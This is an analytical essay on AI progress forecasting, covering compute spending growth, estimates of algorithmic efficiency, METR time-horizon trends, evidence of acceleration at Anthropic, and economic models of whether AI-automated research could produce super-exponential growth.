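Spending by the biggest cloud companies on chips, data centers and other equipment has been growing about 70 percent a year. Together with a 49 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar, that gives 2.5-fold growth in computing power a year, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. Chip designers may be able to keep improving performance per dollar for a long time, but growth in spending is limited by the income available to pay for it.

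Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. At 70 percent growth a year, it would reach 10 percent of today's world output in a little over four years and all of it in under nine.

The leading developers have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world total has grown because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, rising from about 100,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million over the two years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. If they started with 20 percent and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. If the world total grew only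 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of the world's AI compute in about three and a half years.

After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Even with better chips, investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to keep the world's compute growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $50 trillion in 2031, about half of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

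Lack of money has not yet stopped the growth in spending on AI compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to an analysis on the same page, financing is unlikely to be the first thing to hold Anthropic back. However, the large cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment in that quarter than their operations brought in. Once they do, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing their investment.

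Plans for the next year or two already point to slightly slower growth. OpenAI has forecast data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of the earlier threefold. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At one doubling every seven months, the record would be about 6 million by then, so the trend will break unless someone builds a larger site. (Developers can also spread one training run over several sites.)

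Compute would keep growing even if investment stayed flat, because companies would still add chips every year, and each year's chips would be about 1.5 times as powerful as the previous year's for the same money. The growth rate of compute would fall over several years towards the rate of improvement that chip designers could sustain.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Nobody can count algorithmic progress as one counts chips. For an older and a newer model with the same score,

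yearly gain = (old compute / new compute)^(1/years between them).

If a model from 2022 needed eight times as much compute as one from 2024 to reach the same performance, efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. Models rarely match exactly in performance, so researchers fit a curve to many models at once. The curve relates performance to compute and release date, and researchers count the effect of release date, with compute held fixed, as algorithmic progress.

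An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, from 2024, applied this method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured how well the models predicted the next words in standard collections of text. According to *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a summary of research on the subject, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

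Genewein and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues' 2025 work on joining benchmarks gives a faster rate, about sixfold a year. The two figures measure different abilities, so the difference between them doesn't mean that the growth rate doubled. Training a model to reason step by step before it answers improves its results on tests of mathematics or programming, but hardly changes how well it predicts text. An analysis in Epoch AI's list of work on software progress found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

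Other estimates are closer to the older figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two of them alongside the 8-month halving time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, which implies a halving time of 6 months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, or a halving time of 7½ months, from the falling cost of using openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

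The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first is about training up to 2023, Amodei's is a guess, and the third is about running models. A new method can make a model cheaper to run but not to train, or the reverse. Each estimate also gives only a single average rate of progress, with enough uncertainty to hide a moderate speed-up or slowdown.

### Gains that depend on scale

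Most of these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the 2024 estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

They first ran ablation experiments, which remove an innovation from a small model and measure how much performance suffers. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other papers that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold. Together, the two groups account for a gain of less than 100-fold, with a factor of at least 220 left to explain.

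The team then trained models at several scales and found that much of the missing gain comes from innovations that help more as compute increases. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the main stage of training, to such innovations.

If an algorithm helps more at larger scale, measured efficiency can rise simply because compute grows. Suppose an algorithm multiplies efficiency by C^0.3, where C is training compute and the exponent is only illustrative. Every tenfold increase in compute then doubles the algorithm's advantage. If compute grows fivefold a year, measured efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year even if nobody invents anything new. Effective compute is proportional to C^1.3, so it grows exponentially as long as C does, but slows more sharply when growth in C slows.

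Some of the algorithmic progress that looks independent of compute may therefore result from buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues instead interpret the record as many small improvements that add up. The experiments are evidence against that interpretation for pre-training, but the scale-dependent gains are less certain because the experimenters had to extrapolate from their own models to much larger ones. Small innovations may also matter more in later stages of training.

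Algorithmic progress has been much slower for small models than the usual figures imply, so a rate measured at one scale may not hold at another.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than training efficiency has risen, by any estimate of the latter. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the price fell 13-fold a year on average across benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and science. In their paper on prices, Gundlach and colleagues found a fivefold to tenfold decline a year.

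The rate of decline varies widely around the average. In an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, it ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Better hardware and better algorithms explain only part of the 13-fold annual fall in the price of a fixed piece of AI work. If chips give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the price should fall 4.5-fold, which leaves a further factor of almost three to explain. Genewein and colleagues point to more efficient ways of serving many users at once and to competition, which forces sellers to accept smaller profits. Companies can cut their profit margins only so far, so that part of the decline can't continue indefinitely.

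Prices also track how quickly an existing ability becomes cheaper, not how much it costs to reach a new one. Over the same years, the cost of training frontier models kept rising 3.5-fold a year. A rapid fall in prices greatly affects how many people can use AI, or how many copies of a model a company can run, but it is poor evidence that the best models are improving faster.

| Measure | Estimated yearly gain | What it includes |
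|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given accuracy in predicting text, to 2023 | 2.8-fold | Better pre-training, and some effect of larger scale |
| Training compute for a given score on joined benchmarks | 6-fold | Also reasoning and other later training |
| Price of open models, adjusted for hardware | 3-fold | Efficiency in running models |
| Price of a given benchmark score | 13-fold on average | Also cheaper hardware, better serving and lower profits |

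### Steady, slowing or accelerating?

None of these measures shows that the growth rate of the inputs is rising. Growth in the chip supply has slowed since 2023, and growth in the largest training runs may have slowed too. The faster estimates of algorithmic progress measure different things from the slower ones. The inputs alone would therefore produce, at best, steady exponential growth for the next few years, which would slow once spending on chips stops growing faster than the economy.

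The next table shows how much a slowdown would matter. It assumes threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, except in the last row, where efficiency doublings slow as much as compute doublings. To convert effective compute into time horizons, it assumes that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate, and that its growth slows in proportion to the growth of effective compute.

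| Case | Compute per year | Effective compute per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5-fold | 15-fold | 3.6 months |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 11-fold | 4.1 months |
| Training grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 4.8 months |
| Growth comes only from better chips | 1.5-fold | 4.5-fold | 6.5 months |
| The same, and algorithms slow equally | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 14 months |

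A thousandfold rise in the time horizon requires ten doublings, which would take three years on the recent trend, more than five in the fourth case and about twelve in the last. The delay to AI from a chip shortage therefore depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress requires growing compute, either because the gains appear only at scale or because researchers need chips for their experiments.

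Faster algorithmic progress, perhaps from AI that does research, could make up for slower growth in compute. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow tenfold a year, about twice as many doublings a year as now, just to keep effective compute growing at its present rate.

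## Whether capability growth has sped up, and whether data could show it

The inputs to AI have grown at steady or slowing rates, but most measures of capability have risen faster since 2024 than before. The growth rate may have risen once and then settled, which would put AI on a steeper exponential, or it may still be rising, in which case growth may be super-exponential. The measurements are fairly good evidence that growth sped up, but much weaker evidence that it is still speeding up.

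### From seven months to less than four

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it had been doubling about every 7 months since 2019. That August, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The trend became steeper when METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the new figures, reports that horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling every 3.5 months, compared with about threefold a year before. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months.

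The last two estimates are almost identical, which fits a single speed-up around 2024 better than a continuing one. If each doubling had taken 10 percent less time than the one before, as in AI 2027's rule, a doubling time of 3.5 months at the start of 2026 would have fallen to about 2.6 months by the autumn. But each estimate is an average over many months of releases, so a recent change would be slow to show up.

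METR also changed its tasks between the two estimates, and horizons measured on different sets of tasks can't be directly combined into one trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the tasks METR used before its January revision. A year later, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Combining those two numbers would give a doubling time of 4.8 months, but a proper trend requires testing old and new models on the same tasks.

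Some errors could bend the trend line. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 59 minutes in early 2025, so this flat stretch may have exaggerated growth in 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain the fast growth since then.

ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. METR's estimates of recent models' time horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. The published data are not detailed enough to test this.

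The newest models are also the hardest to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the interval runs from about the same horizon as Opus 4.5's to one more than ten times as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress.

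The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it partly to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for correct results, and expects that expansion to reach its limits soon. The November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet. But even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been, and they stay ahead even if the old pace returns.

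### Eight curves and four measures

One way to test a curve is to fit it to early data and check how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures of capability: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics tests and the other from WeirdML.

It compared eight candidates: a single straight line, a pair of straight lines (one for reasoning models and one for all other models), a line that could bend once, and five upward curves. The curves ranged from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity.

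Epoch AI fitted each candidate to the data up to some date and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It prepared the data in four ways, because a period with many releases can look like faster progress. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation changed which candidate predicted best.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons means exponential growth in hours, so the best description was a switch from one exponential to a faster one. But on each measure taken alone, several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth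 rate.

WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line fitted best. Its tasks allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

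The eight candidates also leave out the most relevant curve, ordinary hyperbolic growth of the horizon in hours. If the horizon followed dA/dt = kA^p with p above 1, its logarithm would rise as −log(t* − t), and none of the candidates has that shape. Epoch AI fitted its hyperbola to the logarithm of the horizon, so in hours the curve has the form e^(b/(t* − t)), which rises even faster than hyperbolic growth as t approaches t*. The comparison is still good evidence of a speed-up.

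### The assessment at Anthropic

Anthropic tracks its own models with AECI, an internal version of ECI that uses some private benchmarks. The models' scores rose linearly until April 2026, when the company tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview scored about 161, two months after Opus 4.6 scored about 153. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

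The size of the speed-up depends on where the new line begins. If it begins at Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, at Opus 4.6, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but the 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Anthropic then placed its next release, Opus 4.7, only about one point above the old line.

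Later in the year, METR had much more evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

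The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Across METR's alternative choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 with models from all developers included, which METR says may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

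Alternatively, Mythos may have been a single jump that left the slope unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this reading defensible for the public models alone, but not when the unreleased ones are included. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump combined with a steeper slope is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the points quite well. The recent line for the other models, with Mythos left out, was even steeper, at 34.8 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those two lines can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old speed for much of 2026 and reached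 twice that speed only recently. A series of lines, each steeper than the last, would mean super-exponential growth in time horizons, but dprkay warns that the whole pattern could be noise.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Readers can't check the 80 percent estimate. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version includes the AECI scores, so outsiders can examine the change of slope themselves, as dprkay did, but they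 have to trust METR about its cause.

The factor of two also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because AI has automated that research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

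The measures give different dates for when progress sped up. Epoch AI's results point to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and METR's horizons also began to double faster around then. AECI rose in a straight line through that period and began to rise faster only in late 2025. If horizons depended on AECI in the way that Ho and colleagues found they depend on ECI, this later speed-up should have cut the horizons' doubling time from 3.5 months to less than two, but Kinniment and colleagues found that it was 3.6 months.

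The gap may exist partly because Anthropic sped up more than other developers. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the doubling time would have fallen only to 2.5 months. Unreleased models and averaging over long periods could explain more of the gap. But until someone explains the gap, the accelerations of 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence for one trend that keeps getting steeper, because no single measure clearly shows both.

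### Why different curves look alike

Suppose a time horizon grows from one hour to 33 hours in two years. The table shows, in hours, four paths it could take and how each continues over the next six months.

| Month | One exponential | One change of slope | Two changes of slope | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
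| 18 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 24 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 30 | 79 | 105 | 123 | 1,050 |

The single exponential doubles every 4.8 months. With one change of slope, the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6 at month 12. With two changes, it falls from 7.6 months to 5.4 and then to 3.2. The hyperbola has a growth exponent of about 1.4 and reaches infinity at month 32.

In the first two years, the three accelerating curves never differ by more than about 30 percent. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over twenty. Testing many models helps, because errors that affect only one model tend to cancel out. That may be enough to distinguish the accelerating curves from the single exponential, which is 75 percent above the hyperbola at month 12, but probably not to distinguish them from one another, especially since a mistake in the length of a long task affects every model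 that attempts it.

By month 30 the hyperbola is ten times as high as the curve with one change of slope, so the two are easy to tell apart, but the hyperbola diverges two months later.

A better fit also doesn't settle whether growth is hyperbolic or a series of exponentials. On a logarithmic plot, a hyperbola has three adjustable parameters, a line with one bend has four, and each further bend adds two. With enough bends, a line can closely follow any smooth curve, including a hyperbola, so its good fit is weak evidence that growth was a series of exponentials.

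Small choices in the calculation can also change which curve fits best. In 2025, a hyperbola seemed to fit METR's time horizons well, but after a correction it fitted worse than an exponential.

More precise data would narrow down which of these curves fits past growth but would not settle what comes next, because, as Ord argues, returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The date when the growth rate changed can be more informative than the shape of the curve, because it can be compared with other events at the time. For example, reasoning models appeared in 2024 and could have raised the growth rate once without any feedback from AI to AI research.

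### Exponential on which scale?

Chess ratings show how much the shape of progress depends on the scale. The Elo system turns a rating difference d between two players into odds:

odds of the stronger player = 10^(d/400),

where the odds are the stronger player's expected share of the points divided by the weaker player's. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every extra 120 points doubles them. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. Both describe the same games.

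ECI has the same mathematical form, with benchmarks as the opponents. Going from 20 to 80 percent on a benchmark multiplies the odds of success by 16, and this takes far fewer ECI points on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML. GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore implies odds about 70 times as high on an ARC-AGI task and about five times as high on a WeirdML task, and neither figure is the true size of the improvement.

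Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show whether AI is improving exponentially. That would require an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. A benchmark score usually ranks models correctly, but Lewis points out that a small rise in the score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, the first few successes matter far more than a later rise in the success rate.

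This is a strong objection to calling capability itself exponential or hyperbolic, because a change of scale can remove a gradual bend and turn either curve into a straight line. It is a weaker objection to the claim that progress suddenly sped up. If progress becomes twice as fast at some moment, it does so on every smooth scale, because rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after that moment by the same number.

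Real data give only average slopes over a period. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average slope over 19 months with the average over the following year, when the models were better. If a point of AECI takes less work to gain at 160 than at 140, some of the speed-up comes from the scale. METR notes that Anthropic's models are close to the top of many benchmarks, which makes the highest scores harder to interpret. A scale can also have a sharp bend of its own, as the time horizon does at both ends of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

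### Does the time horizon have to become infinite?

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow super-exponentially regardless of recent data. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, argues, as Lifland does, that an AI that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

On METR's definition, matching people is not enough to give an AI an infinite horizon, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. A human-relative horizon, proposed in 2026, is instead the greatest task length at which the AI succeeds at least as often as people do. An AI that matches people at every length therefore has an infinite horizon.

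Ord's earlier work on failure rates allows a rough calculation of how such a horizon would grow. The chance of success on a task of length t was 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k), with k around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Setting the two chances equal gives

human-relative horizon = T_AI · (T_AI / T_human)^1.6,

where T_AI and T_human are the ordinary 50 percent horizons. Each doubling of the AI's ordinary horizon makes the human-relative one about six times as long. If the ordinary horizon grows exponentially, the human-relative one does too, only faster, and it never becomes infinite.

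For the human-relative horizon to become infinite, the AI's k would have to fall to the human value of 0.37, so that its success declined no faster with task length than people's does. Ord found almost no change in k as models improved. If k did start to fall steadily, and the AI's ordinary horizon was already longer than the human one, the human-relative horizon would shoot up to infinity as k reached 0.37. This could happen without any abrupt change in the AI itself, which would only have caught up with people on long tasks.

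So Kokotajlo's argument is sound if the horizon is defined relative to people and AI will one day match them on tasks of every length. It doesn't establish when the horizon will start to grow faster than exponentially, or that AI research would speed up at that point.

The first published version of the forecast has done badly so far. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that AI 2027's super-exponential curve reached an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours in November, but only at 50 percent success. The 80 percent horizon is usually at most a third of the 50 percent horizon, so the forecast was probably too high by a factor of at least two and a half. This is evidence against that curve and its starting point, but a super-exponential that bends later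 or less sharply could still fit.

### Benchmarks and work inside companies

AI companies have begun to publish how well their models do the work of the companies' own staff, and the results imply far shorter horizons than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR horizons at 80 percent success and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times too long for both companies. Naam's ratios imply that AI reaches 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

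A constant gap between benchmark and real horizons would not affect the growth rate. If every real task were 33 times as hard as a benchmark task of the same length, real horizons would follow the same exponential about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did.

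OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

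These figures give a rough doubling time. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks, going from 23 to 46 percent in seven months takes one and a half doublings of the horizon, or one every four to five months. If success falls less steeply, as the low 80 percent horizon suggests, the same improvement takes more doublings, so the horizon grew faster. The calculation also puts the 50 percent horizon in October at about two and a half hours. That is roughly a tenth of the 27 hours that the best public models reached on METR's tasks, a much smaller shortfall than at 80 percent success.

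OpenAI's data covers only tasks that staff chose to hand to agents. As agents improve, staff probably give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Staff may also learn which tasks agents do well and hand over more of those, which would exaggerate the progress.

One of three reader objections that Naam lists is that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten the 80 percent horizon far more than the 50 percent one. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, an AI must succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. This shortens the 80 percent horizon by a factor of almost four if the failure rate is constant, and about nine with the falling rate that Ord now prefers. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, but they don't obviously explain why the gap would widen.

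A second objection is that ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. The conversion to hours is exponential, so a small error in the score becomes a large one in the horizon, and the newest models are far beyond those that Ho and colleagues used to derive their formula. A third is that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this because the company has not published comparable figures, which Naam criticises.

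METR's update also found that AI does worse on work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A single round of results measures ability at only one point in time, so it can't show whether AI's judgment is improving as fast as its programming. METR would have to repeat these tasks with later models to find out.

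## AI that does AI research and the condition for a rising growth rate

Measurements of AI capability do not yet show whether growth is a steeper exponential or has a rate that keeps rising. Separate evidence comes from the mechanism behind the growth. If AI does the research that improves AI, economists' models of research give an exact condition for the growth rate to rise, and data on past research can be used to estimate roughly whether AI would meet it.

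A feedback loop in which AI does AI research does not guarantee a rising growth rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that ideas can become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. An intelligence explosion therefore might not follow from the loop, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, according to a research note for METR (2026). Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while others mean only feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth. "Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capability that becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean years of progress compressed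 into months or less. Because usage varies, Cunningham and colleagues look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which the growth rate rises even if human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed.

### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones described research with the equation

dA/dt = c · L^s · A^(1−b).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent s measures how much extra labour helps. If s is 1, twice as many researchers make improvements twice as fast. Economists usually expect s to be below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

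Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = c · L^s / A^b.

More labour raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it. Kremer's assumption that technology's growth rate is proportional to population is the case where s is 1 and b is 0, so past progress has no effect.

Suppose people do all the research and their number grows exponentially. Technology then settles at a constant growth rate, at which L^s and A^b grow equally fast and cancel out. Every time L doubles, A has to double s/b times to keep up. This ratio,

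r = s/b,

is the returns to research. If r is 0.8 and the number of researchers doubles every five years, technology doubles every six and a quarter years. Growth is exponential whatever the value of r, but only for as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. If it stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given ability a fixed amount of compute can run. Research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, L = C · A, and Jones's equation becomes

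dA/dt = c · C^s · A^(1+s−b).

If compute is fixed, this is dA/dt = kA^p again, with p = 1 + s − b. Growth is hyperbolic if p is above 1, which means s is greater than b and r is above 1. Doubling A now also doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, but ideas become harder to find, which divides it by 2^b.

Ord notes that Moravec and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had long ago made the same substitution in models where AI helps computer chips improve faster. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because the AI researchers grow in number but not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent.

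The table compares r = 0.8 with r = 1.2 at fixed compute. In both cases b is 0.5, so p is 0.9 and 1.1 respectively. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace of training efficiency.

| Doublings of efficiency | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 23 | 20 |
| 10 | 63 | 45 | 34 |
| 20 | 188 | 90 | 50 |
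| 30 | 439 | 135 | 59 |
| No limit | never | never | 67 |

With r at 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last. The two cases reach a 32-fold improvement only six months apart, but after a thousandfold improvement the growth rate has halved in the first case and doubled in the second.

If compute keeps growing exponentially, an r slightly below 1 can still lead to very fast progress. For any r below 1, efficiency settles into exponential growth at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute, which is four times for r = 0.8 and 19 times for r = 0.95. If r were 0.8 and the compute available to AI researchers doubled once a year, efficiency would eventually double four times a year, compared with about 1.6 to 2.6 doublings a year in recent estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's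 *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats fixed compute as a conservative assumption in this respect.

### How quickly progress would speed up

Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, work through a faster case. They average estimates from three fields of AI research to get s = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4 and p 1.39. Each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what used to be a year's progress takes five weeks. The formula reaches infinity about two months later, though Chan and colleagues stress that real constraints rule this out.

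Whether growth accelerates depends on r, and how fast it accelerates depends on s − b. An s of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of improvement, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. If s is 1 and r stays the same, b is 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If s is 0.5, it takes about 44 months.

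It is usually easier to estimate r from past data than s or b. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that if labour and technology have both grown exponentially, their growth rates determine only the ratio of s to b. It is therefore easier to estimate whether automated research would accelerate than how sharply.

The calculation may also overestimate how long the speed-up takes, because it starts from today's pace, and AI that could do all the research would probably make progress faster from the outset. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of such a workforce from the amount of text that OpenAI's computers can generate, about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor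 of about ten. This assumes that an AI with expert ability costs no more to run than current models. If automation doubled the initial pace, the speed-up would take half as long.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Erdil and colleagues estimated r in several areas of software, including linear programming and SAT solvers. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. SAT solvers work out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once.

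| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.8 | roughly 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for problem solvers excludes values below 1. Erdil and colleagues estimated a value of about 0.25 for the whole United States economy.

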